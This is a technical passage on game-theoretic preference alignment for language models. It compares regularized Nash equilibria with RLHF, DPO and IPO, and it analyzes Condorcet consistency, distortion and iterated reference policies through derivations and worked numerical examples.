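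Liu and colleagues justify the limit by noting that τ is typically small in practice. But how small τ must be depends on μ and on which method the developer uses. Suppose the best response is a 60-token summary and μ gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.4, so the whole summary has a probability of about e^(−55). Suppose also that all other responses have equal rewards and the best one beats each of them 90% of the time. The other responses can then be treated as a single response, and the two-response formulas apply.

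At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the Nash shift is 0.4/0.008 = 50. This is too small to offset a starting point of −55, so the Nash policy gives the best summary less than 1% of the time. The RLHF shift at the same τ is about 275, so the RLHF policy almost always gives the best summary.

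## Which payoff makes the Nash policy exactly the RLHF policy?

With a KL penalty, the two policies differ because the game's payoff is a win probability, while RLHF maximizes reward. If the payoff is instead the log-odds of winning, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the game's equilibrium is the RLHF policy for every reference policy μ and every τ above zero. No other payoff gives this result at the same τ, except the log-odds plus a constant.

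### A game that pays the log-odds

Let Ψ be a function of a probability. When one player draws y and the other draws y', the first receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and the second receives Ψ(P(y' ≻ y)). Each player's payoff is still reduced by τ times the KL divergence of that player's policy from μ. The ordinary game is the case Ψ(t) = t.

Now take Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)). Under Bradley–Terry the odds of preferring y to y' are exp(r(y) − r(y')), so the payoff is r(y) − r(y'). A player who uses π against π' gets

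Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π, μ) − Σ π'(y') r(y').

The first two terms are the RLHF objective J(π), and the player can't influence the third. The player's best choice is therefore the RLHF policy, whatever the opponent does. The opponent faces the same problem, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use the RLHF policy.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, mention the same correspondence for the game without a penalty.

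### Why it has to be the log-odds

Two responses are enough to rule out every other payoff. Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability p, so that the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The best reply to an opponent who uses π shifts the log-odds of y1 against y2 by 1/τ times

π(y1) [Ψ(1/2) − Ψ(1 − p)] + π(y2) [Ψ(p) − Ψ(1/2)].

The first bracket is the advantage of y1 over y2 when the opponent gives y1, and the second is its advantage when the opponent gives y2. If both players use the RLHF policy in equilibrium, this weighted average must equal log(p/(1 − p)).

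Now vary μ. The RLHF policy's π(y1) can take any value between 0 and 1, while log(p/(1 − p)) stays the same. An average of two fixed numbers doesn't change with the weights only if the numbers are equal, so each bracket must be log(p/(1 − p)). The second bracket then gives

Ψ(p) = Ψ(1/2) + log(p/(1 − p)).

Since p was arbitrary, Ψ is the log-odds plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the players' choices. The result requires equal τ, because a payoff of c times the log-odds gives the RLHF policy with penalty weight τ/c. The proof also needs more than one setting of μ and τ, because if μ is always uniform and τ is always 1, the payoff log(t/(1 − t)) + t(t − 1/2)² also passes the two-response test.

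Under other payoffs, the game may not have a single equilibrium. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a game with payoff log P(y ≻ y') is neither antisymmetric nor constant-sum. Suppose y1 beats y2 90% of the time, μ gives y1 one time in 60,000, and τ is 0.1. The game then has three equilibria in which both players use the same policy, giving y1 about 0.6%, 50% or 99% of the time. Giving y1 instead of y2 raises a player's payoff by log 5 if the opponent gives y1 but only by log 1.8 if the opponent gives y2, so the gain from y1 grows as the opponent gives it more often.

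The result also depends on the game applying Ψ to each pair before averaging. With p = 0.9, a uniform μ and τ = 1, the RLHF policy gives y1 90% of the time. Against that policy, y1 wins 54% of the time and y2 wins 14%. The log-odds of these averages differ by 1.98, while the reward gap is 2.20, so a game that averages first has a different equilibrium. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a game that averages first and pays the logarithm of a response's average win probability. It shows that this game describes where repeated best-of-N sampling ends up. In that procedure, developers draw several responses, keep the one with the highest reward, and build the next policy from the results. The paper's raters always choose the response with the higher reward, so their preferences are not Bradley–Terry.

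### When the ordinary payoff works

The log-odds are special only because Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function. If preferences have the form F(r(y) − r(y')) for some other increasing F, the payoff that recovers r(y) − r(y') is the inverse of F. The ordinary payoff therefore gives the RLHF policy when preference is linear in the reward difference:

P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + r(y) − r(y').

For example, rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.1 mean that y2 beats y1 90% of the time, y2 beats y3 80% of the time, and y3 beats y1 60% of the time. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the regularized Nash policy and the maximizer of expected reward minus the penalty are both (0.017, 0.936, 0.047). For the two to match, RLHF has to use these rewards rather than the ones a Bradley–Terry fit would assign to the same data.

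A linear model requires all rewards to lie within 1/2 of each other, because otherwise some probabilities would exceed 1. It also requires the margins above 1/2 to add up along any chain of responses. The running example doesn't meet this second requirement. The margins of y2 over y3 (0.318) and y3 over y1 (0.167) add up to 0.485, but the margin of y2 over y1 is only 0.4.

### Fixing the opponent: DPO and IPO

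Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use a transformed payoff without a game. Their family of objectives, ΨPO, keeps the opponent fixed at the distribution s from which developers sample the compared responses. The policy maximizes

Σ Σ π(y) s(y') Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) − τ KL(π, μ).

With the log-odds payoff and Bradley–Terry preferences, the opponent again contributes only a constant, so the solution is the RLHF policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid training a separate reward model, has the same solution. Any policy π that is positive wherever μ is positive is the RLHF policy for the reward τ log(π(y)/μ(y)). DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and maximizes over π directly.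 With unlimited data and no restriction on the policy, this yields the RLHF policy for the fitted reward.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is the case Ψ(t) = t. Its objective is the RLHF objective with P(y ≻ s) as the reward, so the closed form gives π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ s)/τ). If the compared responses come from the reference policy, this becomes

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ).

This policy is the best reply to an opponent who always uses μ. At equilibrium, the exponent would contain P(y ≻ π), the win probability against the trained policy itself.

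In the running example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, IPO's solution is about (0.013, 0.936, 0.052). A player facing this policy would do better by playing about (0.017, 0.944, 0.040), which matches the regularized Nash policy to three decimal places.

The gap is wider when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier three-response cycle with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, IPO gives about (0.549, 0.094, 0.357), while the regularized Nash policy is (0.475, 0.174, 0.352). As τ goes to zero, IPO puts all its probability on C, the best response to μ, which mostly gives A. B then beats IPO's policy two times in three. The regularized Nash policy approaches an even mixture, which no policy beats. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) gives the stronger guarantee of being unbeaten by any policy as a reason to train toward the Nash policy.

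IPO reaches its solution by a kind of linear regression. For each recorded comparison, it takes the winner's log-ratio to the reference minus the loser's, and penalizes the squared distance of this difference from 1/(2τ). Averaged over raters, the target for y against y' is (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ. Write g(y) for the log-ratio of y. At the minimum the errors for each response z average to zero over its opponents, so

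Σ s(y) [g(z) − g(y)] = (P(z ≻ s) − 1/2)/τ.

The left-hand side is g(z) minus a constant, which gives the IPO formula. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the same kind of equation, with a logistic curve instead of the straight line. DPO and IPO therefore order the log-ratios the same way, by win probability against s, and differ only in the gaps between them. Without ties, both concentrate on the same response as τ goes to zero, so IPO can miss the Condorcet winner in the five-rater example, just as RLHF does.

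### Letting the opponent follow the policy

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces online IPO, which turns IPO's best reply into an equilibrium by sampling both responses from the policy being trained. A preference model compares the two responses. Each gradient step treats the sampled pairs as fixed, so it ignores how the update changes later samples.

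When training comes to rest at a policy π, the sampling distribution s is π itself. IPO's solution then reads

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

which is the fixed-point equation of the regularized game, so π is the regularized Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as gradient ascent in the game against a copy of the current policy.

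This identifies the fixed point but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. If developers solve each IPO problem completely before drawing new pairs, every round is a full best reply, and the policy can spiral away from the equilibrium when τ is small, as in the three-response cycle.

A variant called IPO-MD draws the pairs from a mixture m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β, as the practical version of Nash-MD does for its opponent. At rest, π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ). Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by μ(y)^β gives

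m(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((1 − β) P(y ≻ m)/τ).

So the mixture is the regularized Nash policy for a penalty weight of τ/(1 − β), which is a third higher than τ when β = 0.25. The trained policy is a best reply to this mixture and generally isn't the regularized Nash policy for τ.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF policy remains a resting point of DPO when sampling is online, because the true reward fits the data from any sampling distribution. They also show that with two responses, online IPO's solution is a resting point of online DPO only if the responses tie.

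Outside Bradley–Terry, however, online DPO also approaches the unpenalized game as τ shrinks. At a resting point that gives every response in μ's support some probability, the implied reward τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) reproduces each response's win probability against π. But σ(t) is at most 1/2 + t/4 for positive t, and the implied reward of z is at most τ log(1/μ(z)). Averaging over opponents drawn from π then gives

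P(z ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + (τ/4) [log(1/μ(z)) + 1/e].

As τ goes to zero, any limit of these resting points is a Nash policy over μ's support, because no response in that support can beat it more than half the time. Sampling from the current policy is enough to produce this result, even with a Bradley–Terry loss.

Calandriello and colleagues tested the online methods on summarization with a 770-million-parameter policy. At small τ, IPO and DPO did about equally well against an RLHF baseline, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ increased. This fits the quarter bound from the previous section, although the learned preference model need not follow Bradley–Terry. With each method at its best settings, online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons judged by a larger model. IPO-MD also beat Nash-MD in 61%, even though those two have the same resting points at equal τ and β. Differences in optimization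 and tuning can evidently produce gaps of this size, so the win over DPO is weak evidence about which target is better.

### Which payoffs respect majority preferences?

Shi and colleagues study the game without a penalty, assuming that no two different responses tie, and ask which functions Ψ make it select sensible responses. In their version, the first player maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), the second minimizes it, and the solution is the first player's policy.

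Their Theorem 3.1 concerns Condorcet consistency, which here means that the Condorcet winner is the unique solution whenever one exists. The game has this property if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The function Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. To see why the condition is sufficient, let c be the Condorcet winner. The first player guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving c. If the first player sometimes gives another response, the second player can always give c and push the payoff below Ψ(1/2).

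When there is no Condorcet winner, a weaker requirement applies to the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. With a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In a three-response cycle, it contains all three. A game is Smith consistent if its solutions give only responses from this set. Theorem 4.2 of Shi and colleagues states that, for Ψ continuous at 1/2, this holds if and only if

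Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The first condition, antisymmetry, ensures that any policy earns exactly Ψ(1/2) against itself and that the value of the game is Ψ(1/2). Suppose a solution mixes responses from inside and outside the Smith set. The opponent can play only the inside responses, in the same relative proportions. The solution's inside responses then earn Ψ(1/2) on average, because their gains and losses against each other cancel, while its outside responses earn less. Its overall payoff is therefore below the value of the game, which contradicts its being a solution. If it gives only outside responses, the opponent can play any response from the Smith set and again hold its payoff below Ψ(1/2).

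The payoff Ψ(t) = log t is increasing, so it satisfies the Condorcet condition, but it is not antisymmetric, and its solution can be a response that loses to every other. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with probabilities of 2/3, and each beats D with probability 0.51. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each member of the cycle gets an average payoff of (log 1/2 + log 2/3 + log 1/3)/3, or about −0.732, while D gets log 0.49, or about −0.713. Always giving D is then a solution. Relative to a tie, the logarithm lowers the payoff for a loss more than it raises the payoff for an equally large win, so a response that always loses narrowly can do better than one with mixed results.

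If no comparison is unanimous, the ordinary payoff and the log-odds both satisfy the Smith condition. The log-odds game therefore extends RLHF beyond Bradley–Terry while preserving the Condorcet winner, which RLHF with a fitted reward can lose. Shi and colleagues also apply their results to errors in a learned preference model. An estimate that puts every comparison on the correct side of 1/2 preserves the Condorcet winner, but staying within the Smith set also requires antisymmetry, which several preference models in use don't guarantee.

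### Can the game reproduce the raters' proportions?

If 51% of raters prefer y1 to y2, both RLHF and the ordinary game without a penalty always give y1. One alternative is a policy that gives y1 51% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this generalizes to π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues, following Xiao and colleagues, call this the preference-matching policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ makes this policy the unique solution of the game for all Bradley–Terry preferences (Corollary 5.4). The underlying theorem covers payoffs that are the same for every response against itself and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. A unique solution that uses every response must earn the same payoff against every opposing response. Only payoffs of the form a + b/x, where x is the ratio, can achieve this for all targets. The constants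 a and b would then have to depend on the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model, and the theorem excludes such dependence. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth function could work.

The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. In such a game with the log-odds payoff, a uniform μ and τ = 1, the RLHF policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so the equilibrium is exactly the preference-matching policy. A uniform μ would be a strange reference for a language model, but the penalty then amounts to an entropy bonus, which developers can add without a reference policy.

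### What the log-odds cost

The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the payoff as raising it from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this emphasis potentially undesirable. When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, a single near-unanimous comparison can outweigh all the others.

Suppose B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time. Without a penalty, the Nash policy chooses C 71% of the time in the ordinary game and 85% in the log-odds game. If A's win probability against B rises to 99.9%, C's share stays at 71% in the ordinary game but rises to 89% in the log-odds game. As that win probability approaches 100%, so does C's share in the log-odds game, even though C loses to B 60% of the time.

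A fixed opponent makes the problem worse, because the log-odds payoff may then favor a response other than the Condorcet winner. Suppose y1 beats y2 60% of the time and y3 90% of the time, while y2 beats y3 99.9% of the time. Against a uniform opponent, y1 has the higher average win probability, 0.667 to 0.633, but y2 has the higher average log-odds, 2.17 to 0.87. ΨPO with the log-odds favors y2 because it beats y3, the worst response, so often. DPO favors y1 because its fitted reward ranks responses by average win probability. The two methods agree under Bradley–Terry but not in general.

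Small samples can also make a comparison look unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time, and the estimated log-odds will be infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF often avoids this problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, so they proposed IPO, which has a bounded payoff.

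## What does the KL penalty do to Condorcet consistency?

Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. Adding any penalty makes it give other responses too, and a heavy penalty can make one of them more likely than the winner. How often the policy gives the winner depends on τ, on the winner's margin over its rivals and on how often μ produces the winner.

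### The Nash policy without a penalty

Liu and colleagues proved that, when preferences have no ties, the Nash policy outputs only the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it outputs only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

If the Smith set has three members, the Nash policy gives each of them with positive probability, but a larger Smith set can include responses that the policy never gives. In an example from the same paper, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y4, y3 beats y1 and y4, and y4 beats y1, always with probability 2/3. All four responses are in the Smith set because they lie on one cycle, but the only Nash policy chooses y1, y2 and y3 with probability 1/3 each and never chooses y4. Against this policy, y4 wins with probability 4/9.

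With the KL penalty, the regularized Nash policy instead outputs y4 about 14% of the time when μ is uniform and τ = 0.1 (found by solving the fixed-point equation numerically).

### Why any penalty breaks strict consistency

The same thing happens when there is a Condorcet winner. We can see how much probability the other responses keep by rewriting the fixed-point equation. Its logarithm is

log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ − log Z.

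Now average both sides over responses drawn from π_τ. The left-hand side becomes KL(π_τ, μ), and the average win probability is 1/2, because π_τ wins half the time against itself. Subtracting the average from the original equation removes Z:

log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = KL(π_τ, μ) + (P(y ≻ π_τ) − 1/2)/τ.

The regularized Nash policy gives every response y a probability of at least μ(y) e^(−1/(2τ)), because neither the KL divergence nor the win probability can be negative. This bound is tighter than the μ(y) e^(−1/τ) that Vojnović gives. At τ = 0.1, even a response that every rater rejects keeps at least about 1/148 of its reference probability. The policy therefore never puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner unless μ already does.

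A weaker property still holds: if μ(y\*) > 0, training always raises the Condorcet winner y\* above its reference probability. Since y\* beats every other response and π_τ gives some of them positive probability, y\* wins more than half the time against π_τ, which makes the right-hand side of the equation positive.

RLHF has no such property. In the five-rater example, y3 is the Condorcet winner but y1 has the highest fitted reward. With uniform sampling, a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, RLHF lowers y3's probability from 33% to about 5%, while the regularized Nash policy raises it to 64%.

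### Is the winner at least the most likely response?

With the KL penalty, the Condorcet winner may not even be the most likely response, which matters because developers might accept some probability on other responses if the winner had the most. The five raters provide an example. They prefer y3 to each of y1 and y2 60% of the time, and they always prefer y1 to y2.

The win probabilities of y1 and y3 against π_τ differ by 0.5 π_τ(y2) − 0.1, so if μ is uniform,

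π_τ(y1)/π_τ(y3) = exp((0.5 π_τ(y2) − 0.1)/τ).

Thus y1 is more likely than y3 whenever the policy gives y2 more than 20% of the time.

To find the τ at which they are equally likely, set π_τ(y2) to 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for each of the others. Against the policy (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), y1 wins with probability 0.56 and y2 with probability 0.26. The fixed-point equation then requires

0.4/0.2 = exp((0.56 − 0.26)/τ), so τ = 0.3/log 2 ≈ 0.43.

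y1 and y3 can tie only at this value of τ. The equilibrium changes continuously with τ, so y1 is ahead at every larger τ and y3 is ahead at every smaller one.

| Penalty weight τ | y1 | y2 | y3 (Condorcet winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.270 | 0.359 |
| 0.43 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.643 |
| 0.05 | 0.146 | 0.026 | 0.828 |

The 20% limit also appeared with the fitted reward, which ranks y1 first if y2 makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. That sampling share stays fixed during RLHF, but the regularized Nash policy depends on its own share of y2. Since y2 is the weakest response, a smaller penalty reduces that share, and once it falls below 20%, the Condorcet winner ranks first.

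The threshold also depends on μ. If μ gives y1 and y3 the same probability and gives y2 more than 20%, the same calculation puts the threshold at

τ = 0.3/log(2μ(y2)/μ(y1)).

For μ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the threshold is about 0.11. If μ gives y2 a probability of at most 20% and splits the rest equally between the other two responses, y3 is the most likely response at every τ, so there is no threshold.

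These thresholds are far above the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for summarization. At that value and with a uniform μ, the five raters' equilibrium puts more than 99.99% of its probability on y3. But a language model's reference policy is far from uniform, and it may rarely produce the best response.

### How much probability the winner gets

Suppose y\* beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Against π_τ it ties when π_τ also gives y\* and has an advantage of at least δ otherwise, so

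P(y\* ≻ π_τ) ≥ 1/2 + δ(1 − π_τ(y\*)).

As shown earlier, this win probability is also at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y\*)). Combining the two gives

1 − π_τ(y\*) ≤ τ log(1/μ(y\*))/δ.

The left-hand side is the total probability of all the other responses. It falls to zero as τ does, but the bound is weak when μ rarely produces the winner. For example, if the winner beats every rival 60% of the time and μ produces it one time in a million, then δ is 0.1 and log(1/μ(y\*)) is about 13.8. The bound then guarantees the winner a probability of 95% only if τ is below about 0.00036. At τ = 0.008 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

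We can do much better by keeping a term that this argument drops. Write w for π_τ(y\*) and m for μ(y\*). The rewritten fixed-point equation gives

δ(1 − w) ≤ τ [log(w/m) − KL(π_τ, μ)].

Treating all the other responses as one can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL(π_τ, μ) ≥ w log(w/m) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − m)).

Substituting this and dividing by 1 − w leaves

w/(1 − w) ≥ (m/(1 − m)) e^(δ/τ).

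The penalized game multiplies the winner's odds by at least e^(δ/τ), and by exactly that much if the other responses all tie with one another and lose to the winner by exactly δ.

In that case, a Condorcet winner with probability one in a million under μ has a probability of about 2% at τ = 0.01, 21% at τ = 0.008 and 99.8% at τ = 0.005. The probability reaches 50% at τ = δ/log(1/m), or about 0.0072. A small change in the penalty can therefore move the policy from almost never giving the Condorcet winner to almost always giving it.

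No single value of τ guarantees the Condorcet winner a high share on every prompt. For any fixed τ, the policy produces the winner at most e^(1/τ) times as often as μ does, so the winner's share goes to zero as its probability under μ does. To guarantee it a high share, developers need to know something about both its margin and its probability under μ.

Munos and colleagues may want the penalty to keep the policy from favoring a Condorcet winner that μ almost never gives. Such a response may be a Condorcet winner only according to a preference model that has seen nothing like it, and they motivate the penalty partly by the model's inaccuracy in such cases.

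### When there is no Condorcet winner

Without a winner, the corresponding goal is a policy that no other policy beats by much. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives the exact payoff of any policy π' against the equilibrium of the regularized game, which is 1/2 − τ KL(π', π_τ). In terms of win probability, this means

P(π' ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π', μ) − KL(π', π_τ) − KL(π_τ, μ)].

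The KL divergence of π' from μ is at most log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives any response in its support. This recovers the earlier limit on how often any policy on that support can beat π_τ:

1/2 + τ log(1/μ_min).

Vojnović notes that the limit is informative only if τ log(1/μ_min) is below 1/2.

For the three-response cycle with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, the bound is 66%. Without a penalty, the best reply is to always give C, which wins only about 55% of the time, so the bound is loose but still useful.

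For whole texts, τ log(1/μ_min) is usually not small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^60 possible responses of 60 tokens. If μ can produce all of them, the least likely has a probability of at most about e^(−649), so τ log(1/μ_min) is above 5 even at τ = 0.008. The earlier bound for a single response uses that response's own μ(y), so it still limits how often π_τ loses to responses that are reasonably likely under μ.

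The penalty can also move probability out of the Smith set. Let S be a group whose members all beat every outsider by at least δ. Let w and m be the total probabilities that π_τ and μ give to S, and let π_S and μ_S be the two policies restricted to S and renormalized.

Since π_S ties with itself on average, it beats π_τ with probability at least 1/2 + δ(1 − w). Putting π_S into the exact formula above and separating the divergence within S from the divergence between S and the rest gives

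log(w/(1 − w)) ≥ log(m/(1 − m)) + δ/τ − KL(π_S, μ_S).

For a single winner, the last term is zero, which gives the previous bound. For a cycle, it can be positive because balancing the members of the cycle moves the policy away from μ.

In the earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle, D ties with all three and μ is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). If D instead loses narrowly to each of the others, winning 49.9% of the time, the regularized Nash policy at τ = 0.01 still raises D's probability from 40% to 43%. The cycle's advantage over D is too small to offset the penalty for diverging from μ as far as the cycle requires. As τ goes to zero, δ/τ grows without limit, so D's probability also goes to zero.

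### From a heavy penalty to a light one

As τ grows, π_τ approaches μ, so each response's win probability against π_τ approaches its win probability against μ. Vojnović expands the equilibrium around the reference policy and finds, to first order in 1/τ,

π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ).

If one response has a higher win probability against μ than another, it therefore also has a higher log-ratio to the reference once τ is large enough.

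RLHF produces the same order if developers sample the compared responses from μ. Halpern and colleagues show that RLHF's log-ratios rank responses by Borda score, which in this case is the win probability against μ. So under a heavy penalty, the regularized game ranks responses as RLHF does and shares its failure to put the Condorcet winner first.

The changes still differ in size, but adjusting RLHF's penalty weight can remove most of the difference. For the five raters with uniform sampling, the differences in fitted reward are between 4.5 and 4.7 times the differences in win probability against μ. RLHF with a penalty weight of 4.6 gives (0.377, 0.270, 0.353), close to the regularized Nash policy of (0.372, 0.270, 0.359) at τ = 1, even though the preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. Both policies give y1 a higher probability than the Condorcet winner.

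As τ falls toward zero, the two policies diverge, with the regularized Nash policy moving toward y3 and the RLHF policy toward y1. In the game, τ controls both the policy's distance from the reference policy μ and how much the outcome depends on success against μ versus success against the strongest alternatives.

The KL penalty preserves other properties of the Nash policy better than it preserves Condorcet consistency. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) credits Korkmaz with proving that the regularized equilibrium satisfies both population consistency and a modified form of Pareto optimality, and that it approximately resists strategic misreporting.

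Population consistency means that if two groups of raters separately lead to the same policy, the combined group leads to it too. This follows from the fixed-point equation. If π satisfies it for both groups with the same μ and τ, averaging the logarithms of the two equations gives the equation for the combined group.

The Nash policy without a penalty is also cloning consistent, meaning that adding a duplicate of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. With a penalty, whether this holds depends on the reference policy μ. If the original and the duplicate split the original's reference probability, the other responses keep their probabilities. But suppose two responses tie and μ is uniform, so each gets probability one half. Adding a duplicate of one and keeping μ uniform raises the combined probability of that response and its duplicate to two thirds.

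### Average utility

Condorcet consistency depends on majorities, regardless of how much each rater cares. A policy can also be judged by the average utility it gives raters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* does this using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility a method achieves. The penalized game still has a distortion guarantee, which doesn't require a Condorcet winner.

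This is the guarantee given earlier for raters who each follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with rewards equal to β times a utility between 0 and 1. Compared with any policy no further from μ, π_τ achieves at least the fraction

F = (2/β) · (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))

of the average utility. To prove it, write W(π) for the average utility of policy π and start from an inequality for a single rater with utilities u and v for two responses:

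σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)(u − Fv).

If u is at least v, the inequality holds because the slope of σ is never above 1/4 and F is at most 1. If u is smaller, it holds because the logistic curve lies above the straight line from 0 to β, whose slope is F/4. Averaging over raters and over responses drawn from π_τ and another policy π' gives

P(π_τ ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) [W(π_τ) − F W(π')].

If π' is no further from μ than π_τ is, then π' can't beat π_τ more than half the time. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so W(π_τ) ≥ F W(π').

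F is about 92% at β = 1, 39% at β = 5, and 20% at β = 10. A larger β makes individual raters more consistent, but their comparisons contain less information about how strongly they feel.

The comparison is only with policies at the same KL distance or less. Under a very heavy penalty, π_τ is almost equal to μ and so are all the policies it has to compete with, which makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. For a policy π' further from μ, the same argument gives a weaker result:

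W(π_τ) ≥ F W(π') − (4τ/β) [KL(π', μ) − KL(π_τ, μ)].

*Distortion of AI Alignment* uses an example to show why no method can improve on F when each rater makes one comparison. A small minority has utility 1 for one response and 0 for the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for that response and a small utility for each of the others. The group sizes make every comparison an even split.

With β = 5 and a small utility of 0.01, for instance, the minority is about 2.5% of raters. Its favorite has 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others, so any method is likely to miss it when there are many responses. If the minority were slightly smaller, its favorite would lose to every other response but still have the highest average utility, and a rule that follows majorities would tend to avoid it.

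RLHF can do far worse when there is a KL limit. The same paper proves that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. A numerical example based on the paper's construction has β = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. Two raters in 10,000 have utility 1 for b and 0 for the others. The rest have utility 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Raters prefer a to b 73% of the time, and a has about 500 times the average utility of b.

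But b does slightly better than a against c. If c makes up 99.995% of the sampled responses, with a and b sharing the rest equally, the fitted reward ranks b above a. Suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c, so the KL limit effectively restricts the choice to a and b. RLHF then moves toward b, while the game's solution moves toward a because it depends on the direct comparison between a and b.

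This example depends on an extreme mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference policy. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) predicts that ranking by Borda score, and hence RLHF, will do better when the mismatch is smaller. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

The guarantee for the regularized Nash policy also concerns only the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally large groups, each with utility 1 for its own favorite response and 0 for the other's. The population is evenly split, so the regularized Nash policy equals μ. If μ gives the first group's favorite 90% of the time, average utility is 1/2, the best any single policy can achieve, but the second group's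 utility is only 0.1.

Brodkey and colleagues therefore train a policy that can respond differently to different groups, and prove the same worst-case guarantee for every group at once. They also show that the loss shrinks when a group's members nearly agree on their favorite, provided the KL limit allows the policy to produce that favorite. In their test on human ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with NLHF.

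## Does updating the reference policy restore the coincidence?

Under Bradley–Terry, updating the reference policy restores the coincidence in the limit. Developers can keep τ fixed, solve the penalized problem, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. RLHF and the Nash method then both approach the highest-reward response that μ can produce, although their policies still differ after any finite number of rounds. When there is no Condorcet winner, the two methods normally converge to different policies.

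Write μ_0 for the original reference μ, and μ_k for the policy after k rounds.

### Repeating each method

With a fixed reward, every round of RLHF multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r(y)/τ) and normalizes. After k rounds this gives

μ_k(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(k r(y)/τ),

which is the RLHF policy for the original reference with penalty weight τ/k. Ten rounds at τ = 1 are the same as one round at τ = 0.1, so the policy tends to the highest-reward response.

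In the game, the exponent in each round is the win probability against the policy which that round produces. Multiplying the rounds together gives

μ_k(y) ∝ μ(y) exp([P(y ≻ μ_1) + … + P(y ≻ μ_k)]/τ).

A single game at τ/k would have k copies of the same win probability in the exponent. Here the opponent differs from round to round, so k rounds at τ generally don't produce the same policy as one round at τ/k.

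Here are the two sequences for the running example with a uniform μ and τ = 1, with the game solved numerically in each round.

| Rounds | Repeated RLHF | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.083, 0.750, 0.167) | (0.272, 0.417, 0.311) |
| 2 | (0.012, 0.942, 0.047) | (0.216, 0.505, 0.279) |
| 4 | (0.000, 0.997, 0.002) | (0.125, 0.674, 0.202) |
| 10 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) | (0.015, 0.942, 0.043) |

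The quarter bound applies in every round, so the game needs more than four times as many rounds as RLHF to reach the same log-odds between two responses. RLHF gives y2 more than 99% of the time from the fourth round on, and the game does so from the sixteenth. The two sequences also pass through different policies. When the probability of y2 is about 94.2%, y3 is four times as likely as y1 under RLHF but only about 2.8 times as likely in the game.

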